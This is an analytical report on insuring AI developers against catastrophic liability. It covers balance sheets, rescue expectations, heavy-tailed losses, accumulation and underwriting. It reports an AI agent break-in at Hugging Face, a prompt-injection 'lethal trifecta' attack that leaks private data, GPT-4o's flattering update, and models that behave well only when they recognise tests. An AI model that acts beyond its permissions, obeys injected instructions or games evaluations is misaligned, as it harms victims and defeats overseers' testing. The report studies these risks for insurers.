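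At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may have to issue later, such as those promised to staff. But the company does not hold that money. To raise $1 trillion for damages after an accident, it would have to sell new shares to investors who knew their money would go straight to the victims. They would buy only if they thought the business was still worth more than the damages.

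An accident that did $1 trillion of harm would probably also drive away customers and might lead governments to ban the model. If Anthropic's value fell by a third from $1.5 trillion, the damages would take the remaining $1 trillion. If the claim were $100 billion, Anthropic could lose 90 per cent of its value, even starting from the lower valuation of $1.1 trillion, and still be worth more than it owed.

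Trout discusses work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that shareholders in a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. For demand, A should therefore be the company's total value just after the accident, before it pays damages. A developer with $50 billion in the bank could be worth $600 billion at that point because of the profits investors expect from it. Its shareholders would then bear the whole of a $500 billion judgment, and the judgment-proof argument would not apply.

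#### OpenAI, xAI and the rest

Outsiders know less about OpenAI's finances. It had $10 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to the Russian-language Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. A $20 billion claim would use up the whole round, and OpenAI would have to find other money to cover its losses. To raise $100 billion at the November valuation, it would have to sell 8 per cent of the company, or more if the accident had lowered the valuation.

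xAI now belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, and its offer price valued it at about $1.77 trillion. But US law does not generally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's damages. If a court held only xAI liable, the victims might not be able to reach most of that money. Alphabet could similarly benefit if one of its subsidiaries were the only defendant.

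The table assumes that the parent company pays. Its figures for the four large technology groups and Mistral are from 2025.

| Developer | $20 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Pays | Probably pays, perhaps with borrowing | More than its net assets; survival depends on its value after the accident |
| Anthropic | Pays from cash | Pays from cash, but may struggle to meet later commitments | Probably bankrupt |
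| SpaceX (xAI) | Probably pays | Needs new money | Probably bankrupt |
| OpenAI | Probably needs new money | Needs a great deal of new money | Probably bankrupt |
| Mistral and similar start-ups | Bankrupt | Bankrupt | Bankrupt |

The largest developers could therefore pay for the losses that insurers might conceivably cover. Judgment-proofness can explain why a small start-up would not want $20 billion of cover, but it does not explain well why Anthropic or Alphabet would go without it. In 2025 Trout, to his surprise, reached a similar conclusion about safety. He had earlier called judgment-proofness the industry's main problem, but decided that competition for customers and other pressures probably distort developers' behaviour at least as much.

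### If the government might pay

An expected government rescue lowers demand much as bankruptcy does, because the developer would be paying to insure losses that someone else might bear. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the way expected help weakens people's reasons to protect themselves. He argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help.

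If r is the chance that the government pays, the company's own expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × min(A, H). The insurer's price does not fall, because an insured company would collect from its insurer and would not need the rescue. In the simple version of the $10 billion claim, cover is worth $180 million and costs $160 million. If the developer's executives thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a rescue that also prevented the distress costs, the cover would be worth only $90 million to shareholders. They would decline it if they thought the chance was above one in nine.

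How much an expected rescue weakens demand for insurance depends on the form it takes. A government loan on easy terms would benefit the developer's shareholders. But when the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80 per cent of the company. Shareholders who expected that kind of rescue would still have a strong reason to insure. If the government instead paid victims directly, the developer would benefit only if the payments reduced what victims could claim from it.

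Governments have sometimes increased demand for insurance by explicitly promising help. Trout says US schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents led companies to buy more private insurance, because the government offered a predictable backstop and asked for more private cover in return. But he also cites evidence that the terrorism scheme, which does not charge according to risk, made insurers less careful than those in countries with comparable programmes. An implicit promise of help also reassures AI developers, but does not require them to buy insurance.

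Nobody knows whether a government would rescue an AI developer. Anthropic's suppliers expect hundreds of billions of dollars from it, and several of them, including Nvidia and Broadcom, bought its shares in the private sale, so its failure could hurt much of the technology industry. But many of its customers could switch to a rival's model, and a government could let the shareholders lose everything while another company took over the data centres. A rescue seems unlikely for a $10 billion claim that Anthropic could pay from cash. It is more plausible for a claim of several hundred billion dollars, but at that size limited assets may already have weakened demand for insurance.

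### If the government would punish instead

A developer might instead expect a disaster to turn governments and the public against it. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI, even though nobody had reported losses anywhere near $100 million. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups is also suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. These cases make a generous rescue harder to take for granted, though a government might act differently if a leading developer were about to collapse.

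Executives who stopped expecting a rescue would have more reason to insure. But large enough penalties could make insurance less valuable again, because insurers often cannot cover them. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion after an accident owed $20 billion in damages and $40 billion in penalties. Without insurance, its shareholders would lose everything. With $20 billion of liability cover, they would keep $10 billion, so half of the insurer's payment would in effect go towards the penalties. If the penalties were $50 billion or more, the shareholders would gain nothing from the policy.

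## Whether catastrophic AI losses can be insured

A developer that wants billions of dollars of cover still has to find an insurer willing to sell it. Insurers traditionally look for many similar policyholders whose losses are independent. The losses should be accidental and have a definite time and amount. Insurers also need to estimate the chance of a loss, and customers have to be willing to pay the resulting premium.

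House fires meet these conditions well. An insurer with 100,000 houses, each with a 1-in-500 chance of a fire in any year, expects about 200 fires a year and will almost always see between 160 and 240. An insurer of leading AI developers might have five customers and no past catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen.

### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association has applied them to generative AI. According to CSIS's summary of that assessment, generative AI violates three criteria, strains five and largely meets one. The three it violates concern the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry, where the buyer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. The Geneva Association says its ratings are subjective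 and offers them as a basis for discussion.

Those ratings are for generative AI as a whole, including chatbots that defame people and models that infringe copyright. A catastrophic claim against a developer gives somewhat different results:

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Catastrophic claim against an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Partly met: accidents qualify, but criminals choose their targets |
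| Maximum possible loss | Small enough for the insurer to survive | Met only if the policy has a limit |
| Average loss | Moderate and fairly stable | Not met: there are no past catastrophes to average |
| Frequency | Enough losses to learn from | Not met |
| Information | The buyer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Doubtful: a developer knows about its own near misses |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs and is affordable | Depends on whose estimate of the risk is right |
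| Limits | High enough to be useful | Not met for losses in the billions |
| Public policy | Cover does not reward wrongdoing | Mostly met for accidents |
| Legality | The law allows the cover and is clear about what it must pay for | Allowed, but the law on damages is unsettled |

Catastrophic AI losses differ from other AI losses most in their frequency. The Geneva Association expects generative AI to cause enough losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate how often they happen. That is plausible for wrong answers from chatbots, but disasters costing $1 billion should stay too rare for such an estimate.

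Leung and colleagues use a shorter list of six criteria and apply it to one type of loss at a time. Losses from a model's false output meet all six. Losses from the failure of a model that many businesses share do not meet three of them, because they are not independent, have no clear maximum and would require an unaffordable premium.

AI losses may not be very definite either. Trout and colleagues point out that a faulty agent often keeps producing plausible but wrong work instead of crashing. A coding agent might introduce a flaw into 300 banks' software in March, with nobody noticing until November. The insurer and the developer would then have to agree on when the loss happened and whether it was one loss or 300.

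### Few losses to learn from

Insurers can work with a small chance if they know what it is. Economists use the word ambiguity for uncertainty about the chance itself.

Suppose an insurer thinks a developer's annual chance of a $10 billion claim is either 0.2 per cent or 1.8 per cent, with equal probability, so its best estimate is 1 per cent. Ten years without a claim would lower that estimate only to 0.94 per cent, because a developer with the lower chance would have a 98 per cent probability of no claims in that time, and one with the higher chance would still have an 83 per cent probability. If the insurer watched five developers with the same unknown chance for ten years and saw no claims, its estimate would fall to about 0.7 per cent, and there would still be a 31 per cent probability that the true figure was 1.8 per cent.

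Ambiguity also links otherwise unrelated policies. If the technology is more dangerous than an insurer thought, the insurer has probably undercharged every developer it covers. This is one reason insurers tend to quote higher premiums for ambiguous risks than for known ones.

The calculation above assumes that the chance stays the same for ten years, which is very unlikely for AI. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents on sale at the end of a one-year policy can handle tasks eight times as long as those on sale at the start. Hardly anyone still uses the products that caused losses in 2024.

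There are more data on smaller incidents. AIUC, Trout's employer, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about four-and-a-half-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. A lower rate of everyday errors would also be weak evidence about disasters, and Trout and colleagues think the largest losses from single incidents are growing.

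The sizes of past losses are also hard to use for pricing a catastrophe. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a refund policy with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An average of the two would be useless, and because the settlement was over pirated books, an insurer can learn almost nothing from it about the chance that an AI agent shuts down a chain of hospitals.

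Insurers do not necessarily cover the most common AI losses. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that matched insurance cover to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident. Drift may not be newsworthy enough to be reported, but insurers may also prefer losses they can easily define and measure.

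The best reply to the argument from ambiguity is that insurers have priced new dangers before. According to Trout and colleagues, by the 1970s insurers were estimating the risk of nuclear accidents remarkably accurately from very little data, partly because their own engineers inspected the plants. But a reactor changed little in the year after an inspection, whereas AI systems change quickly. Trout and colleagues think this speed could help, because the cycle of building an AI system, using it and learning from it takes about eight months, compared with about 50 years for nuclear power. Shorter cycles should help insurers with common failures, but will help much less with a disaster that has not happened in any of those cycles.

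### When the largest losses dominate

For some risks the average loss is hard to estimate even with a lot of data, because a few enormous losses account for most of the total. Statisticians say these risks have heavy tails, and often describe them with the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss in the data, the chance that a loss X is larger than some amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x of at least m.

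The tail index, α, determines how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely to be exceeded if α is 1, and one-fifth as likely if α is 0.7.

The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. For example, suppose m is $1 million and α is 1. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are then a tenth as common as losses between $1 million and $10 million, but ten times as large. Each tenfold band therefore adds the same amount, about $2.3 million, to the average. There are infinitely many bands, so the average is infinite.

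A policy limit makes the insurer's average payment finite again. The table shows that payment for each loss, ignoring any retention:

| α | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Limit of $50 million | Limit of $1 billion | Limit of $1 trillion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | $2.7 million | $2.9 million | $3.0 million | $3 million |
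| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $4.9 million | $7.9 million | $14.8 million | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | $8.4 million | $24 million | $208 million | Infinite |

Real losses are finite, because there is a limited amount to destroy and a developer can pay no more than it is worth. But with an α of 0.7, the expected loss depends mainly on the largest possible loss. Raising the maximum from $1 billion to $1 trillion makes the expected loss nearly nine times as large, and no insurer has data on trillion-dollar liability claims.

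Some cyber losses seem to be this extreme. In 2010 Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated an α of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach. The tail of dollar losses is probably thinner, because a breach of 100 million records usually costs less per record than a breach of a thousand.

Trout and colleagues argue that AI losses could become heavy-tailed too, but do not estimate α. They cite wrongful death suits and models that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system. They also give estimated US losses of about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and $20 trillion from the COVID-19 pandemic. The average loss across disasters like these depends almost entirely on whether it includes a pandemic.

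Very heavy tails can make pooling harmful. If the tail index α is 0.7 and an insurer sells 100 independent policies without limits, the chance of an extremely high average loss per policy is about four times the chance of a loss that large on a single policy. Each new policy adds another chance of a claim large enough to ruin the insurer. Limits prevent this by capping the payout on each claim, but they leave the largest part of a catastrophic loss with the developer and the victims.

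### Unsettled law

A liability insurer also has to predict what courts will do, and one court's decision can affect many claims. Suppose an insurer covers 200 businesses that face the same kind of AI lawsuit. Each suit is for $5 million, and each business has a 30 per cent chance of losing. If 200 juries decide separately, the insurer will pay $300 million on average, and probably between $230 million and $370 million. If one appeal court settles the question for everyone, the average is the same but the risk is much greater, because the insurer has a 70 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 30 per cent chance of paying $1 billion.

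Trout and colleagues say US liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s partly because legal doctrine changed unexpectedly. Insurers had to pay claims under different rules from those in force when they sold the policies. AI insurers could have the same problem if courts decide that software is a product, or that training advanced models is abnormally dangerous.

Insurability can also be a reason to choose one liability rule over another. Many legal scholars favour strict liability for companies that sell AI, because victims will struggle to prove carelessness or a defect in a system that nobody fully understands. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that these scholars overlook the cost of insurance. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other policies. If the company's liability insurance covers the same injuries, the public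 pays for both, because companies pass their premiums on in higher prices.

Suppose a million customers each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $50,000 hospital bill because of an AI product. The expected cost is $5 per customer, which their health insurers already charge them. Strict liability would add about $5 more to the product's price, plus the liability insurer's expenses and profit. Geistfeld argues that if the extra safety is worth less than the extra cost of insurance, strict liability leaves the people it is supposed to protect worse off.

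Health insurers can often reclaim their costs from a victim's damages, which reduces the duplication, although the legal work is expensive. The objection also seems weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary injuries. Victims' own policies may exclude a power grid failure or a huge cyberattack, or have limits that are too low, so there is less cover to duplicate. Preventing such a disaster is also worth much more than preventing an ordinary injury.

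Strict liability spares an insurer from guessing what a jury will consider reasonable care in building an AI model. But the insurer has to pay even when the developer was careful, so its expected payments rise.

### Crimes and disobedient agents

Insurance is for accidents, and some of the worst AI disasters would begin with someone deciding to cause harm. A developer's liability insurer can still, in principle, cover claims over a deliberate attack by someone else, if the developer did not want or expect it. For example, if a criminal used the developer's model to attack a chain of hospitals and the hospitals sued the developer for having weak safeguards, the insurer could cover the claim, just as an insurer can cover a landlord whose broken lock let in a burglar.

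The policy's wording could still prevent this. The Geneva Association expects insurers to cover negligence but exclude deliberate harmful uses of generative AI, such as deepfake manipulation. The hospitals' claim would not be covered if the exclusion applied to anyone's deliberate acts, but an exclusion limited to the developer's own would change little.

Crime is also harder to price than chance events such as storms, because criminals look for weak targets and reuse methods that work. *AI Catastrophe Risk* describes an attacker who used AI tools to get into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries in early 2026. The devices were exposed and had weak passwords, so he didn't need a new flaw. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, who wrote the paper, work for CyberCube, which sells models of cyber risk to insurers. Trout and colleagues think insurers will always struggle to price or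 control criminal misuse of AI.

An AI agent that acts without permission is harder to classify. Laux and colleagues note that cyber policies distinguish between malicious and accidental acts, and that AI blurs the distinction. They list the Hugging Face break-in as a bad decision by an AI system, separate from attacks by criminals.

OpenAI did not intend the break-in, but a liability insurer might say that OpenAI should have expected one, given its instructions to hack and the earlier losses of control that California alleges. OpenAI could answer that it expected its test environment to contain the agents. Victims suing for negligence usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable, while an insurer relying on an exclusion for expected harm usually has to show that the policyholder knew the harm was very likely. Liability insurance is useful when the harm was foreseeable but the policyholder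 did not know it was very likely. Careful records of near misses could make it easier for an insurer to refuse a developer's next claim, which gives developers a reason not to keep records that are useful for safety.

Some losses are hardly accidental because they follow from how a system works. Leung and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for an agent that can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can hide instructions in that material and get the agent to send him the data. Filters stop about 95 per cent of known attacks. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Leung and colleagues think the sensible first response is to remove one of the three abilities.

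### One failure and thousands of claims

An insurer that covers thousands of businesses can have a different problem, accumulation, which is the build-up of many policies that one event could hit together. Suppose it sells n equal policies. The loss on each has a standard deviation of s (a measure of how much it varies from year to year), and any two losses have a correlation of r. The total loss then has a variance of ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy:

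s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, the loss on each has standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two losses is r. If the losses are independent, r is 0 and the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.01s, so the average loss is very predictable. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average loss is about 0.32s, roughly what it would be with only ten independent policies. Selling more policies would hardly reduce it, because it can never fall below √r × s.

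A rare failure in a shared AI model can produce a correlation of 0.1 between claims from businesses in different industries. Suppose 10,000 deployers use the same model, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of an ordinary claim. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the model fails in a way that produces claims against half of them. The correlation between any two deployers' claims is then about 0.1. In 99 years out of 100, the insurer receives around 200 claims with no sign that they are connected, and in the other year it receives about 5,100.

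If each claim costs $1 million and each deployer pays a premium of $30,000, the insurer collects $300 million a year and usually pays out $200 million. The bad year costs it $5.1 billion, or 17 years of premiums.

In practice, deployers are divided among a few models. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google serve more than 80 per cent of deployments. If the three split exactly 80 per cent equally, each would serve about 2,700 of the insurer's customers. If one provider's model then failed, total claims for the year would reach about 1,500 and cost the insurer $1.5 billion, which is still five years of premiums.

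Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, as AI Central reports. They cannot price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Although 1,000 claims of $450,000 add up to the same amount as one claim for $450 million, the total is harder to predict. An insurer knows the limit on one company's policy, but it often doesn't know how many of its other customers rely on the same model, especially if their policies never mention AI. According to Laux and colleagues, a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude but cannot easily show what it uses Claude for.

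The shared failure can be a change in a model's behavior as well as a crash. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had become overly flattering and could reinforce users' delusions. Trout and colleagues use this as an example of how one company's change can reach every business that relies on its model.

They also describe some protections: each provider has several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build on them keep a rival's model ready as a backup. A backup is very useful in an outage, but much less so if the first model has given bad medical advice for a month before anyone notices. The backup may also depend on the same data centres, because three cloud companies supply roughly 60 per cent of the computing that agents run on.

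### A single huge claim against a developer

Each insurer in a developer's programme knows the limit of its cover, so even if the developer faces a $10 billion claim, an insurer with a $25 million share cannot lose much more than that on the policy. Correlation between policies matters less to that insurer than the chance and size of the claim.

A pool of leading developers would always be small. With five independent developers, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.45s, higher than for the 10,000 correlated deployers. Insurers can partly solve this by adding risks unrelated to AI, such as hurricanes, ships and satellites. A mixed portfolio like this could include a modest share of each developer's insurance programme.

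Contracts also affect which insurers pay. If a faulty model injures the customers of 1,500 deployers, many customers will sue the deployer they dealt with. The developer's terms usually cap what deployers can recover from the developer, so the deployers' insurers would pay most of the claims. The developer's insurers would pay more if the model attacked people who had no dealings with a deployer.

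One insurer could underwrite a share of the developer's liability programme, insure hundreds of deployers and provide cyber cover to some of the victims. It may have approved each policy separately without adding up its total exposure.

### The scenarios insurers have published

Insurers usually study accumulation by imagining a disaster and estimating what they would pay. For AI, they have published many more descriptions than estimates.

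The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at Lloyd's, lists possible AI losses by type of policy. In one example, an AI system that controls drinking water makes an error and people fall ill. In another, AI systems at an airport fail and passengers claim for cancelled trips. An insurer can use the list to notice policies it might have overlooked, but it cannot work out how much money to hold from descriptions alone.

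The association also surveyed underwriters about such scenarios. For professional indemnity insurance, all respondents thought policyholders were already using AI to some extent, and 79 per cent thought this use would increase within a year. But the association said most answers were based on opinion rather than data, according to CSIS.

Laux and colleagues sort AI disasters into six families, from copyright disputes to physical accidents. The family most relevant to accumulation includes compromised models, outages and government orders to withdraw a model, and they assume that such an event could affect all of a model's users at once. Their real example of a withdrawal is Anthropic's Fable 5, which was available for only three days in June 2026 before it went offline for several weeks under government pressure. They do not estimate the insured loss from any of the six families.

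Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also expects a flaw in a widely used AI model to cause losses across industries and countries, and thinks existing methods would struggle to model those losses. A co-founder of the AI insurer Armilla goes further in an announcement from Lockton Re, saying the question is now when AI will cause a systemic event, not whether it will. Armilla gains if businesses worry about such an event, though it would also have to pay some of the claims.

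Some specialists at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter disagree, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They argue that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually worries catastrophe modellers, though they still expect it to make cyber losses more frequent and more severe. Their argument about a single point of failure is reasonable for outages, since businesses depended on a few cloud companies long before they used AI agents. It is less convincing when a model makes the same bad decision in thousands of companies while its servers run normally.

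The available dollar figures are mostly for related disasters:

- An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost between $5 billion and $15 billion, according to industry estimates in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.
- Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated in 2023 that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. They modelled three levels of severity in 107 countries and measured the loss in GDP.
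- Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US several trillion dollars of GDP over five years. They assume that insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators react harshly and investors pull out.

Liability insurers would owe only a small part of these sums, because most people who lose income in a recession have nobody to sue. Trout and colleagues want modellers to produce AI scenarios with the figures insurers use for other catastrophes, such as the loss an insurer should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years. Until then, they expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

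### Insurable at what price?

Insurers can sell cover for risks that fail several of Berliner's criteria. Leung and colleagues regard most AI exclusions as a choice about which policies should cover AI, since one insurer often covers what another excludes. Laux and colleagues also expect insurability to vary with each insurer's appetite for risk, technical skill and policy wording. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb recommends treating AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils", so that a chatbot's data leak is still a privacy claim.

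Despite the low ratings it gives, the Geneva Association urges insurers to start with trial products and imagined scenarios instead of waiting for perfect data. It compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, which began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and very low limits and expanded as insurers gained experience.

Policy wording can solve many of the problems above. A limit caps the insurer's largest payment, a list of declared models reduces the risk from rapid changes in the technology, and an exclusion for failures at a model provider removes much of the accumulation risk. But each clause also leaves out losses that a buyer might want to insure. With enough of them, an insurer could safely sell a $50 million policy to almost any developer, but that policy would cover at most 0.5% of the losses from a $10 billion disaster.

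A price could solve the rest only if both sides would accept it. In the earlier example, cover for a $10 billion claim was worth $180 million a year to a developer with a 1 per cent chance of causing it. An insurer that feared the chance was 1.8 per cent would expect to pay $180 million a year in claims alone, so it would have to charge more than the developer would pay. It might lower its price if it could examine the developer and rule out the higher figure.

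## How an insurer examines an AI developer

Examining a developer is the job of an underwriter, who decides whether to accept a customer and on what terms. Trout and colleagues set out how underwriters could examine companies that use AI agents. Some of this already happens, in AI or cyber insurance, but much of it is a proposal:

| Step | What some insurers already do | What Trout and colleagues propose |
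|---|---|---|
| Application | Questionnaires | Standard application forms for AI |
| Tests and audits | Certificates under the AIUC-1 standard, with tests every quarter | A points score for AI agents, like the one US property insurers use for local fire services |
| Terms | Low limits and exclusions for AI; discounts for good security in cyber insurance | AI premiums that depend on test results and safeguards |
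| Checks during the year | Automatic scans of customers' computer security in cyber insurance | Data on customers' AI use from model providers and cloud companies |
| Claims | Emergency teams of lawyers and technicians in cyber insurance | AI specialists on those teams, and a standard report after each large claim |

The proposals mainly concern companies that build products on someone else's model. Insurers sold OpenAI up to $300 million of cover, but how they examined the company beforehand does not appear to be public.

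### The application

A company usually applies for insurance by answering questions about its revenue, industry and customers. For an AI agent, Trout and colleagues would also ask whether it deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people check it, and how open-ended its work is.

Some of the most useful information may concern the people in charge. An underwriter could ask who manages AI risk, what that person has the power to stop, and whether they can explain basic safeguards. One such safeguard is the "rule of two", which is based on the "lethal trifecta". It lets an agent have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted content, accessing private data, and either sending messages out or making important changes.

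The underwriter would then ask for documents, including pre-release test results, logs of incidents and near misses, accident response plans, and figures on how often human reviewers overrule the agent. For a leading developer, the log of near misses might be the most revealing. An underwriter who knew before July 2026 about the losses of control that California alleges would have had good reason to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests from the internet.

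Applicants often answer an insurer's questions incorrectly, either because they misunderstand them or because they want a lower premium. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues conclude that underwriters are probably too trusting. The gap between the surveys may be smaller than it looks, because a company could manage a simple chatbot adequately and still have no mature way to govern agents.

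### Tests and outside audits

Tests can check some of what an applicant claims. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds:

- Benchmarks put the same standard tasks to many models, which makes comparison easy but reveals little about a particular use.
- Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails at the job it will actually do.
- Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to find out how bad a failure could be.
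- Chaos testing breaks one part of a system, such as one agent in a team, to see whether the damage spreads.

Performance evaluations work best for common failures. If an agent makes no serious error in 3,000 realistic trials, an insurer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million trials without a serious error. The trials would also have to resemble the situations in which a disaster could happen, and nobody knows exactly what those are.

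METR, Apollo Research and other organisations test whether models have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. These tests can help an underwriter estimate how large a loss could be. If a model cannot find new flaws in software, the insurer can worry less about attacks that depend on finding them. If the model can find them, the underwriter still has to estimate how often someone will misuse that ability or the model will use it without permission.

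How much evaluators learn also depends on what the developer lets them see. With public access, they can test a released product and its safeguards. With deeper access, they could read the model's written reasoning, examine records of what agents did inside the company, and study the model without its safeguards. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so an evaluator with only public access could not have tested it. Trout and colleagues would offer meaningfully lower premiums to applicants who allow deeper access, though they accept that it creates security risks and extra work.

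The quality of outside audits probably varies a lot. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance, and few if any are accredited by the national accreditation service. An auditor that misses a serious fault may lose some of its reputation, but the insurer that relied on it has to pay the claim. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to choose good auditors.

Auditors and insurers sometimes have people in common. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani is METR's former chief operating officer and sits on its board, according to the biographies in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. His experience should help AIUC judge tests, but his two roles also give him an interest in both organizations.

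### If the model recognises the test

Anthropic has warned investors that its models may detect when they are being tested. That possibility is a serious problem for an underwriter, because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass all of them and still be dangerous.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would attack outside computers in 1 per cent of the situations that gave it the chance. A safe model never would. The insurer pays for 500 independent tests and sees no attacks. What it should conclude depends on how often a dangerous model would recognise a test and behave well:

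| A dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes all 500 tests | Insurer's new estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.7 per cent | 0.07 per cent |
| 90 per cent of tests | 61 per cent | 6.3 per cent |
| Every test | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |

A set of 500 clean test results is excellent evidence of safety if the model never recognises tests, but no evidence if it always does. The insurer may not know how often the model recognises tests, so it should be slow to offer a discount for good results. A bad result is still informative, because a model that attacks during a test may well attack elsewhere.

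Records of a model's ordinary work could help, since that work is less likely to look like a test. But an agent that answers customers' questions may never get a realistic chance to cause a catastrophe, so a year of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would act if it got that chance.

### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC released the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 for businesses that deploy AI agents. To earn a certificate, a company must have specific safeguards and reach required scores in outside tests. To reduce false output, for example, the standard prescribes filters that check an answer against its sources, and citations that users can follow. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention false output.

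Every quarter, AIUC revises the standard and certified companies repeat the tests. ISO will probably revise its standard about every five years. If a policy requires a company to keep its certificate and the company lets it lapse, the insurer may have grounds to refuse to pay a claim.

Trout and colleagues disclose AIUC's conflict of interest in this comparison and concede that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the ISO standards, and "something of a moving target". AIUC also sells insurance tied to the standard, so it would lose money on claims if the standard were too easy to meet, but it could lose customers if the standard were harder.

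AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A bank could certify a customer-service agent built on Claude, but the certificate would not cover how Anthropic trains Claude or tests its successor. The closest alternative for developers may be the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Trout and colleagues mention but set aside because they focus on agents built further down the supply chain.

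### Accepting or refusing the developer

After reviewing the evidence, the underwriter can accept the developer, refuse it, or ask it to fix some faults first. The underwriter needs to judge even certified agents case by case, because the same agent is much riskier trading shares than summarising documents for a law firm.

An insurer that cannot tell safer customers from riskier ones may lose the safest through adverse selection. Suppose four developers each want $100 million of cover and know their own annual chance of a claim for the full amount: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.5 per cent. Each will pay up to one and a half times its expected loss. The insurer charges each of them the average expected loss, which is $2 million, ignoring expenses.

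The two safest developers would pay at most $0.75 million and $1.5 million, so they decline. The other two have an average expected loss of $3.25 million, but the safer one will pay only $3 million, so it leaves too. Only the most dangerous developer remains, and its premium has to rise to $4.5 million. If the insurer could measure each developer's risk, it could charge them $0.5 million, $1 million, $2 million and $4.5 million, and all four would buy.

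Differences this large are plausible even between similar companies. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted texts from different developers' models of comparable age and ability. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed.

Measuring those differences costs money, so insurers do it more carefully for big policies. People in the industry told Trout that limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. A $300 million programme for a leading developer should therefore get a thorough examination. But if a dozen insurers share it, one with a $25 million share has much less reason to pay for its own tests and may rely on what the first insurer found.

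### Terms that keep the developer careful

An insurer also has to guard against moral hazard, since a developer has less reason to be careful once it has cover. Suppose a safety team costs $3 million a year and halves a developer's annual chance of a $500 million claim from 2 to 1 per cent. The expected saving is $5 million, so an uninsured developer that could pay the claim would keep the team. Insurance changes how much of that saving the developer gets:

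| Policy | Developer's yearly saving from the team | Is the $3 million team worth it to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
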